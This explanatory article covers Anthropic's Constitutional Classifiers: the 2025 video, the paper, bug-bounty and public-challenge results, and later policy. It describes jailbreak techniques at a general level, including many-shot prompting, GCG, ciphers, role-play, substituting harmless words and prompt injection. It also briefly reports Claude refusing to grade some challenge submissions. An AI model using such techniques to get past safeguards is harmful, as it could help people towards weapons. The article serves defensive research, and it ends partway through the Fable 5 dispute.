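# "Defending against AI jailbreaks": Anthropic's 2025 video on Constitutional Classifiers

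## The video and the problem its speakers set out to solve

*Defending against AI jailbreaks* is a 74-minute video that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published on YouTube on 28 February 2025. In it, four Anthropic researchers, Mrinank Sharma, Jerry Wei, Ethan Perez and Meg Tong, explain Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard they helped build. Large language models such as Claude are trained to refuse certain requests, for instance for help making a chemical weapon, but people keep finding wordings that get around the refusal. Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. They are named after their "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content that Anthropic uses to generate their training examples.

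The video was the last of several publications about the same project. The four speakers and more than thirty co-authors released the technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), on 31 January 2025. Three days later Anthropic published a shorter account for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). From then until 10 February it ran a public challenge to break the system. One entrant succeeded with a universal jailbreak, and the speakers discussed that result in the video.

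All four had worked on the system directly. Tong and Wei helped design the programs that write its training data, and Wei also helped lead the training of the classifiers. Perez supervised the first stages of the project and Sharma the later ones. The video is therefore the builders' own account and includes no outside critic. According to getAbstract's *Defending Against AI Jailbreaks* (2025), a summary of the video, the speakers first cover definitions and risks, then the method, then the testing, and finally deployment, company policy and what they learned.

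### What makes a jailbreak universal

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give answers that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks use a very long prompt. Others change only the style of the prompt, such as by scattering capital letters through the words, and others ask the model to play a character who ignores the rules. The underlying weakness is older than chatbots. Ilya Sutskever and coauthors described it in neural networks in 2013.

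Many jailbreaks do little harm. One that gets a model to swear, for example, doesn't help anyone make a weapon. In an *MIT Technology Review* article that also ran as SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), Sharma contrasted such jailbreaks with others that "just turn the safety mechanisms off completely". The team was worried about universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably draw detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. Well-known examples include "God-Mode" and "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to act as a character of that name. The strategy can be automated, so a program that writes a new prompt for each question may also count.

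Behind this definition lies a particular attacker. Sharma and colleagues are chiefly concerned with a non-expert whom a model might raise to expert level in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They argue that serious help of this kind depends on three conditions:

- The answers have to be reliable, because a novice cannot tell a correct procedure from a wrong one.
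- The model has to help with the vast majority of the separate questions that the project raises.
- The answers have to be detailed, correct and specific, since general knowledge will not carry anyone through a laboratory procedure.

According to getAbstract, the speakers use the example of a novice baker who needs guidance on ingredients, oven temperature and timing. A universal jailbreak would get the baker answers at every stage, while one that works only for the oven question would leave the baker looking for a new trick at each of the others. In its May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic similarly expected a would-be weapon-maker to need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months.

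Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why the number of steps matters so much. They treat a complex scientific process as N steps in sequence. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting only partial information, figures based on their most successful tester. If only a detailed answer will do, the chance of getting through all the steps is 0.6 to the power N, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. Real attackers would do better, because partial answers are useful and attackers can ask again or look elsewhere. Real steps are also neither independent nor equally hard, and the paper offers the model only as an illustration. Still, a long process is very hard to finish if the attacker has to get lucky at each step, and a universal jailbreak removes the need for that luck.

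The argument is weaker for attackers who already know a lot. A trained chemist who lacks one step needs only one good answer, which a narrow jailbreak could provide. When Anthropic later deployed the classifiers, it acknowledged in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that the measures were not aimed at non-universal jailbreaks, or at single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

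The video summary and the paper also differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". The summary's example of a narrow jailbreak is a role-play about a television show that yields instructions for making methamphetamine but fails on questions about cybercrime, while universal strategies work in multiple domains. Under the paper's definition, a strategy need only work across one domain. That definition is more useful for interpreting the test results, because Anthropic drew its test questions from CBRN topics and its public challenge dealt only with chemical weapons.

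### Why training the model to refuse was not enough

Claude was already trained to refuse questions about biological and chemical weapons. A common way to strengthen such training is to collect attacks that worked and train the model further to refuse them. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the refusals did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, for example from ordinary text to code. Models trained this way also remain vulnerable to several universal attacks. One is many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Another is GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

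The speakers said that without the classifiers, a person could find a universal jailbreak within minutes by using prompts already shared on social media. In Anthropic's automated tests, 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its own refusals. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the result doesn't measure ordinary use, but it suggests that an attacker who read about jailbreaks beforehand would usually have succeeded.

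Other remedies had drawbacks. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but some of it often remains. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the filtering is hard to revise when a new threat appears. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can make it more robust, but it adds delay and takes more computing. Sharma and colleagues preferred separate classifiers partly because they don't require changes to the main model's training. They thought it unclear whether methods that read a model's internal activity could match the classifiers on their own.

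The team also wanted to block attacks while keeping the model usable. This was harder than blocking attacks alone, which a system could do by refusing everything. The safeguard had to be cheap enough to run, let answers appear word by word as users expect, and seldom refuse legitimate questions. It also had to be adaptable, so that the team could cover a new kind of harm or attack technique without starting again. getAbstract lists this balance among the video's main points, along with a rejection of both over-blocking and under-guarding.

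### Several imperfect layers

No single check met the standard, so the speakers describe their defence with the "Swiss cheese" model, which the paper takes from James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it. If the holes are in different places, the next slice will probably stop whatever gets through the first.

In Anthropic's system, an input classifier examines the user's prompt. The guarded model may then itself refuse to answer. If it does answer, an output classifier checks the text as the model produces it and can stop it partway. Afterwards, automated systems and human reviewers can look through logged conversations for attacks that nobody foresaw.

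The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But attackers search for prompts that all the checks miss, and can keep adjusting a prompt until it passes. In the article that SecurityInfoWatch carried, Yuekang Li, who studies jailbreaks at the University of New South Wales, gave the example of a simple cipher that a capable model might understand while the shield does not. The team had seen part of this problem, and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication that the output classifier couldn't read.

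Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University, who had attacked the system as a participant in Anthropic's earlier bug bounty, also favoured several overlapping defences. And the company had planned along these lines before the paper came out. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan with four layers:

- access controls suited to different groups of users
- real-time classifiers on prompts and answers
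- slower monitoring after the fact, in which a small model might scan conversations cheaply and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model
- procedures for detecting new jailbreaks and patching them quickly

Constitutional Classifiers are the real-time part of that plan. The speakers recommended using them alongside monitoring, rapid retraining and rewards for reported jailbreaks, rather than as a complete defence.

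According to getAbstract, the speakers' stated aim was to raise the effort and expertise an attack needs beyond the reach of typical users, not to achieve perfect security. "We're not saying the system is bulletproof," Sharma had told *MIT Technology Review* earlier that month, adding that requiring enough effort would deter a lot of people.

This is a sensible goal, but with a universal jailbreak, only the first person to find it has to put in the effort. If that person posts it online, the next user only needs to copy it, and that user may well be the novice the defences are meant to stop. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore offers no protection between the time it becomes public and the time the developer blocks it. The speakers' emphasis on rapid response makes most sense as a way to shorten that period. Anthropic has not made stronger claims since. In its 2026 follow-up,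 *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company wrote that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

### The policy behind the work

Anthropic also needed the classifiers to meet its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023 that ties the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Under the version in force when the video appeared, models that reached certain capability thresholds required protections known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The CBRN threshold covered models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers were preparation at that time, as the paper refers to reducing CBRN risks "once these risks become substantial".

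A jailbreak undermines this kind of promise because a safeguard is of little use if anyone can switch it off. The ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed an existing threshold if it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and carried out a further capability assessment. Adequate resistance to jailbreaks was therefore a condition of release, as the speakers had explained, although Anthropic wrote the condition and would itself judge whether it had met it.

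Within three months of the video, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 in connection with its new model Claude Opus 4, according to *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an article from the US policy group ARI. The safeguards included Constitutional Classifiers, along with measures to detect jailbreaks that got through and to improve the defences over time.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy in full, announcing version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier versions committed the company to bringing the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers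 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, keeps a more specific form of the promise for classifiers. It commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", though trusted users can receive exemptions. The broader test, which requires a strong argument that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably defeat the safeguards, is now an industry recommendation. Anthropic expects to meet it continuously but does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting. The policy also sets a separate threshold for models that could help well-resourced teams develop novel weapons, since such teams are more capable than the novice considered in the 2025 paper.

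The company can still hold models back for its own reasons, and by late 2026 it was doing so. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that chief executive Dario Amodei had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Coverage has also been a problem. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described an 11-month gap that Anthropic had disclosed in its own risk report that August. The classifiers were off for these chats, so their strength made no difference. The lapse is less alarming than it would have been in a public product, because the chats involved contractors.

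## How the classifiers are trained and how they block an answer

### A written list of what to block and what to allow

The classifiers' constitution is two lists in ordinary English, one of restricted content and one of permitted content. In their post for general readers, Sharma and colleagues say that the classifiers should, for example, allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. This constitution is separate from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have.

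The paper includes the constitution that Anthropic used for chemical weapons. Its restricted list deals mainly with Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The list covers acquiring and producing these chemicals, preparing them for release, building them into a weapon, and getting around export controls and suppliers' checks.

The permitted list is much longer. It includes the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and batteries, and even "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". Some entries reuse the vocabulary of the restricted list. Purifying a nerve agent is restricted but purifying natural gas is permitted, so a classifier that reacted to the word "purification" alone would get one of them wrong. The permitted list also includes making a bomb, planning an assassination and running a phishing scam. Anthropic doesn't want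 Claude to help with these either, but this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons, and Claude's own training has to handle the rest.

The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from it, keeping a general pool of harmless text in both cases. Including the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. They help because Anthropic sets the blocking threshold to limit the share of harmless requests refused, so a classifier trained on fewer harmless examples can't simply block more. If a classifier scores a question about bleach almost as high as one about nerve gas, Anthropic has to raise the threshold to let the bleach question through, and more attacks then score below it.

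*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that takes the same idea further. Its developer, the American company Astroware AI, presents it as the first of this kind with weights that anyone can download. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful one, the developers generate a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a better average score on seven safety benchmarks than open guards more than thirty times its size. This suggests that the method works outside Anthropic, but the result is for the whole system, not the pairing alone, and the benchmarks cover general moderation rather than universal jailbreaks.

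### Turning the rules into training examples

A classifier needs far more examples than a list of categories provides, so Anthropic has a language model write them. Ordinary Claude would refuse much of this work, so the team uses a helpful-only model, which is trained to help but not to refuse. It writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers. Even this model occasionally refuses or goes off topic, and another model filters out the refusals. Otherwise, some refusals would end up among the "harmful" answers, and the classifier could learn to block them.

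Attackers rarely ask so plainly. To prepare, the team translates the examples into other languages, paraphrases them, varies the developer's standing instructions to the model and rewrites the text in the style of known jailbreaks. It also combines these changes. Each new version keeps the original label because its meaning is the same. For example, a question about buying a restricted chemical might be translated into French, turned into a role-play, or both.

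For the prototype that outside testers attacked, Anthropic also had a model generate new attacks. The model received descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, outlined a conversation in stages and then filled in each stage. This produced longer and more complex attacks than asking the model for a single prompt. Anthropic added successful attacks to a pool of examples for later attempts.

Adding all the supposedly successful attacks to the training data made the classifiers worse. Many of the attacks didn't produce an answer to the original question, and classifiers trained on them refused too many harmless prompts. The team then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question. It balanced them with a similar number of harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks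 and these harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

Anthropic trained the improved chemical-weapons classifiers, which it used in its automated test, without this material. In preliminary experiments, the questions meant to be harmless had come too close to the restricted categories and interfered with the training. Invented attacks are therefore optional, and these classifiers learned to handle disguised requests mostly from the translated and restyled examples.

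The last part of the training data is a fixed set of ordinary, harmless text, which helps reduce false alarms. Anthropic collected it from contractors and did not use customers' conversations.

According to getAbstract, the speakers stress that the team can update the data set instantly when a new threat appears. The team rewrites the relevant part of the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, without having to collect real attacks by hand. Sharma and colleagues did this when they found weaknesses during development, and also to correct over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When a classifier blocked too many questions of one kind, they added that kind to the permitted list and retrained, which reduced false alarms in preliminary experiments.

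"Instantly" is an exaggeration, because although someone can change a rule in minutes, the new classifier still needs training, a threshold and testing before it can be used. The advantage is greatest when the threat is a new kind of content. If attackers find a new way to disguise content that the constitution already restricts, the team has to notice the disguise and add examples of it.

### Checking the question

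Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained further for this task. The prototype's classifiers started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding, so getAbstract's term "lightweight" doesn't fit them well. It better fits the improved version, which started from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

For that version, the team started with a copy of Haiku that had learned to predict text but had no safety training yet, which worked better than starting with the finished model. Sharma and colleagues think safety training gives a model its own tendencies in classifying content as harmful. For example, a safety-trained model might treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, when the constitution restricts only those connected with chemical weapons.

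The input classifier receives the user's whole prompt inside a fixed template. The template contains instructions for the task and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was", and the classifier predicts whether the next words are "harmful" or "not harmful". Language models are already trained to predict the next word, which may be why this worked better than adding a new scoring layer to the model.

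The template also covers secret codes, which the output classifier could miss because it reads only Claude's answer. It requires the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or a new language, whatever the hidden message is, as well as any text too garbled to understand. This rule will flag some harmless puzzles, and it didn't cover every case. In later testing, attackers got Claude to call chemical ingredients "food flavorings". In response, Anthropic's 2026 redesign had one classifier read both sides of the conversation.

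### Scoring the answer as it appears

If the prompt passes, the output classifier checks Claude's answer as Claude generates it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. As soon as this probability exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0.70. The real classifier scores every token, but the table groups tokens into phrases to keep it short.

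| Next part of the answer | Current score | Highest score so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This compound was first made" | 0.05 | 0.05 | The user sees it |
| "in the 1930s and is now banned." | 0.08 | 0.08 | The user sees it |
| "To make it, a chemist would need" | 0.46 | 0.46 | The user sees it |
| "a government licence," | 0.35 | 0.46 | The user sees it |
| "and the first step is to" | 0.81 | 0.81 | The answer stops |

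The scores come from a value head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a number. For the output classifier too, the team got somewhat better results by having the model complete a sentence about the whole text, but they chose the value head because it made streaming simpler. With a value head, the classifier can score the answer as it appears to the user, without starting again from the beginning at every token.

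Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has only one label, y, for the entire answer: 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier has to make a prediction after every token, when it has read only the beginning. For an answer of n tokens, training tries to reduce this quantity, known as the loss:

Loss = λ · NTP + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, pₙ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of harm after one token, p₂ the probability after two, and so on. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong prediction. It equals −ln(p) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. NTP is the next-token-prediction loss normally used to train language models. It limits how far the model drifts from its original skill, and λ sets its weight.

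Sharma and colleagues considered two ways of defining p. The simpler one uses the current score at each token, so every token contributes its own correction, which keeps training stable. The other uses the highest score so far. This is closer to how the system works in practice, because once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score later cannot restart it.

Suppose the classifier raises a false alarm, giving a harmless answer a score of 0.8 at one token and 0.1 at the next. If p is the current token's score, the second token adds a penalty of −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. If p is the highest score so far, it is still 0.8, so the second token adds −ln(0.2), or about 1.61, and every later token adds at least that much. The classifier therefore learns to raise its score only on good evidence that the answer is harmful.

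Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, however, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. The team's solution was to move gradually from one definition to the other:

p = (1 − ω) · current score + ω · highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 when training is three-quarters complete. By then the classifier has learned roughly which tokens matter.

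The single label still causes a problem when two training answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Because their labels conflict, training moves the shared paragraph's score towards 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind Anthropic's redesign, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried a loss that gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so a low score on a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss. They tested it on probes, simple detectors that read the guarded model's internal activity. Probes trained with this loss stopped more jailbreaks than probes trained with the 2025 method, but the gain may not be the same for a full classifier.

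In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) instead changed the labels, marking the point in each harmful answer where the harm begins and labelling everything before it safe. They also found that a streaming guard can appear to work while largely ignoring the answer. In their first training set, about 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could usually predict the label from the question. When they gave it a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier was not given the question, so it could not predict labels this way, but it was also easier to fool with codes as a result.

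### What each part adds

Sharma and colleagues compared the parts of the prototype by trying a random 10% of the human testers' prompts against different levels of protection. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a typical helpful-only answer.

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model with no safeguards | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
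| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference on these prompts, and most of the improvement came from the input classifier. The output classifier then stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks. Because the team added it last, these figures show its benefit on top of an input classifier, not how well it would work alone.

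In Anthropic's automated test of the improved chemical-weapons classifiers, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with both classifiers. The team's choice of prompts explains most of why the same kind of model looked six times easier to break in one test than in the other.

The human testers' prompts included many failed attempts. Testers often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards, which is probably why even the helpful-only model gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time. Someone who disguises a question about a toxin as one about ordinary proteins may get an answer about ordinary proteins. For the automated test, the team combined known jailbreaking techniques and threw out any prompt that didn't work on a helpful-only model, so almost every remaining prompt could succeed unless something blocked it. The grading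 was also more lenient towards the attacker, requiring about a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only answer instead of half the detail.

Adding the two classifiers eliminated about 96% of the successful attacks in the test with the testers' prompts and about 95% in the test with the curated ones. The similarity of these reductions is more informative than either test's attack success rate without the classifiers, which depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

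The classifiers might have learned only to recognise the techniques in their training data. To check, the team set aside 5,681 attacks built with techniques it hadn't used to vary the training examples, some of them new. The guarded system refused over 95% of these attacks, and no single transformation got answers to all ten test questions. The team used its jailbreak data to choose the blocking thresholds, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, which can't adapt to the defence as a human attacker would.

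The automated test judged complete answers, but a real user sees the text as it arrives, so an output classifier could block an answer after the user had already read something harmful. Sharma and colleagues examined this with 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had caught the attack, they cut the answer at the stopping point and had a language model judge what the user would already have read. That text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. These cases are in addition to the 3.3% of answers that the system didn't block at all, so the headline figure slightly understates what an attacker could obtain.

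The team also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same job, with written instructions, time to reason, or 32 examples. Dedicated classifiers based on the smaller Haiku model were more robust than all of these alternatives. More training data and more ways of varying it made them even more robust. In a separate experiment with five model sizes, larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

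In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), Wu and Jerry Wei, who appears in the video, trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a harmless example above a harmful one or, in their main task, a true statement above a false one. In that task, doubling the size of a Qwen2.5 model reduced the lowest achievable error by about 14%. More labels brought a probe's error closer to this minimum but not below it. A probe on the largest Qwen2.5 model needed about 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its minimum error, compared with 8,200 on the smallest.

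These results are for probes, where the relevant size is that of the model being observed, so the exact rates don't carry over to the 2025 classifiers. The results still suggest that generating more examples has diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues had already seen this with Anthropic's own probes, which stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training data.

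## How well the system withstood people trying to break it

Besides its automated test, Anthropic ran two tests in which people tried to break the system. In a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, invited participants attacked the prototype. The other test was the public challenge of February 2025.

| | Invited bug bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active participants | 339 |
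| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

### The invited bug bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty with HackerOne, which organises such programmes. From 800 applications it invited 405 people, including professors, experienced testers of language models and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic described the system's design to the participants and asked them to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten CBRN questions. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered.

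The team used usage logs to estimate how many hours participants spent trying to break the system. They divided time into blocks, counted each block in which a participant sent a query, and chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's figure of "over 3,000" hours is therefore the low end of the range, although participants may have overstated their hours.

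Participants submitted 113 reports. The team set aside 28 as irrelevant, off target or replaced by a later submission, and graded the other 85. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a typical answer from a helpful-only model, though nine answered more than six at that level. When the team required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

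The questions varied a lot in difficulty. Only four reports answered the hardest one at half detail, while more than thirty answered the easiest.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The improved classifiers in the same paper refused far less, but the team tested them only with fixed prompts. The paper therefore didn't show that a single system could fully resist human attackers while keeping a low refusal rate.

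### How the team graded answers

The bounty's result depends on what counts as a harmful answer. To build a rubric for each question, the team collected five answers from a helpful-only model and had a language model list the key harmful details, grouped by topic. An answer earned a point for each topic it covered, and passed if it scored at least half as much as an average helpful-only answer. For one question, the rubric had 12 topics and the pass mark was five. One of the helpful-only answers scored ten.

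Participants learned to exploit the grading rubric. Many replaced the dangerous terms in a question with harmless or vaguer ones, and received general laboratory advice that happened to cover topics in the rubric. Others got very long answers, which scored points because of their length. On the 12-topic question, one submission scored eight without mentioning the toxin. The team read high-scoring answers themselves and found that many lacked the context someone would need to act on them. None of the successful reports relied on established universal jailbreaks such as "God-Mode", which work on models without classifiers.

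Because these scores were inflated, the classifiers seem to have done better than the raw results show, although this depends partly on the developers' own reading of the answers. Sharma and colleagues also warned that the rubric could miss harmful answers. They paid participants as soon as an answer reached half the usual detail, so participants had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. The team did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable for a test of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text, so the surrounding software needs testing too.

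### The public challenge

The public challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 entrants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system, according to Sharma and colleagues' update to their post. All 339 passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who tried but failed it.

For five days, nobody passed all eight levels. On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants did:

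- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who entered as a team, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp used one that Anthropic considered borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last one he had to supply parts of the answer himself.
- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass every level, but not with a universal jailbreak.
- Andres Aldana also passed every level without a universal jailbreak.

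On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. It later added prizes for the other two entrants, bringing the total to $55,000. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection, which slips extra instructions into the text a model reads.

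The headline result is one universal jailbreak, but all four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Someone who wanted only those answers would not care whether getting them took one method or several. Whether a jailbreak is universal matters more if it spreads to people with other questions.

Claude graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. Most affected entrants had resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth. These errors were too small to change the overall results.

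Anthropic gave two reasons why the challenge was easier than real misuse. Entrants quickly learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found.

Both points are fair, but a real attacker would also have some advantages. The challenge lasted only a week, while someone planning a weapon could keep trying for months and would have no reason to report a success. All four entrants who finished did so in the last two days, which suggests that more would have succeeded if the challenge had continued.

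### Minutes against thousands of hours

According to getAbstract, the speakers said that finding a universal jailbreak took minutes without the classifiers and more than 3,750 hours of collective effort with them. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the first figure is the time one person needs to find a prompt that someone else has already published, while the second is the combined time of everyone in the challenge, including those who failed. The average was about 11 hours for each of the 339 participants.

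The time individual attackers needed is a better guide. Cunningham and colleagues later tested another system with separate input and output classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question at half detail, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. That average covers only successful attacks, so a typical attacker should expect to spend longer.

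The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides independent figures. The institute's experts attacked two unnamed systems, released six months apart, with questions about biological misuse. Finding and applying a publicly known weakness in one system took an expert 10 minutes, while developing a new universal jailbreak for the other took more than seven hours. The institute expected a novice to need far longer, but it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

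These figures suggest that strong safeguards raise the effort a skilled person needs for a jailbreak from minutes to between a working day and a working week. That is a large improvement and may stop many novices, but it is far less than thousands of hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, though the institute's experts needed months to develop it.

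### What partial protection does to a long project

Even when attackers get some answers, the classifiers may stop them from finishing a project with many steps. The simple calculation described earlier counted only detailed answers. Sharma and colleagues also built a fuller model that gives attackers credit for partial ones. It assumes that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. With the same 60% and 40% chances of getting each kind of answer, the chance of completing a step is:

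0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing each step is 0.95 without the classifiers and 0.77 with them. Over ten steps, the classifiers cut the chance of finishing from about 60% to 7%, a factor of about 8. Over 50 steps, the factor is (0.95 ÷ 0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. The paper reports a median reduction by a factor of 100,000 in a simulation of the 50-step process. The median is probably higher because a few lucky runs raise the average chance of success but have little effect on a typical run.

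These large reductions assume that the attacker gets only one attempt at each step and that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. The table changes these assumptions while keeping the paper's other numbers. The rows with several attempts assume that the attacker notices each failure and has the same chance of success on the next attempt.

| Assumption | Reduction over 10 steps | Reduction over 50 steps |
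|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each step, all steps independent | 8 times | 36,000 times |
| Up to two attempts at each step | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| Up to three attempts at each step | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| One attempt, but answers have full detail at every step or at none | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

A single retry therefore removes almost all of the reduction over 50 steps. Retrying is harder in practice, because laboratory work takes time and materials, and a novice may not know which step went wrong. The 60% figure also favors the attacker, since it combines all of the best participant's reports and relies on the inflated rubric scores.

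The last row is close to what happens with a universal jailbreak. The result depends so heavily on these assumptions that the model is not a reliable way to estimate how much the classifiers reduce the risk of an attack.

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, using two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. A novice who relied on such answers would probably make many mistakes.

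However, developers cannot count on this effect. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers less, as Cunningham and colleagues warned. The UK AI Security Institute reported that its own universal jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models over a jailbreak that the company called narrow. The case concerned cybersecurity, not CBRN weapons, but it raised the question of whether universal jailbreaks are the right measure of danger.

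According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

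After learning of the Amazon report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

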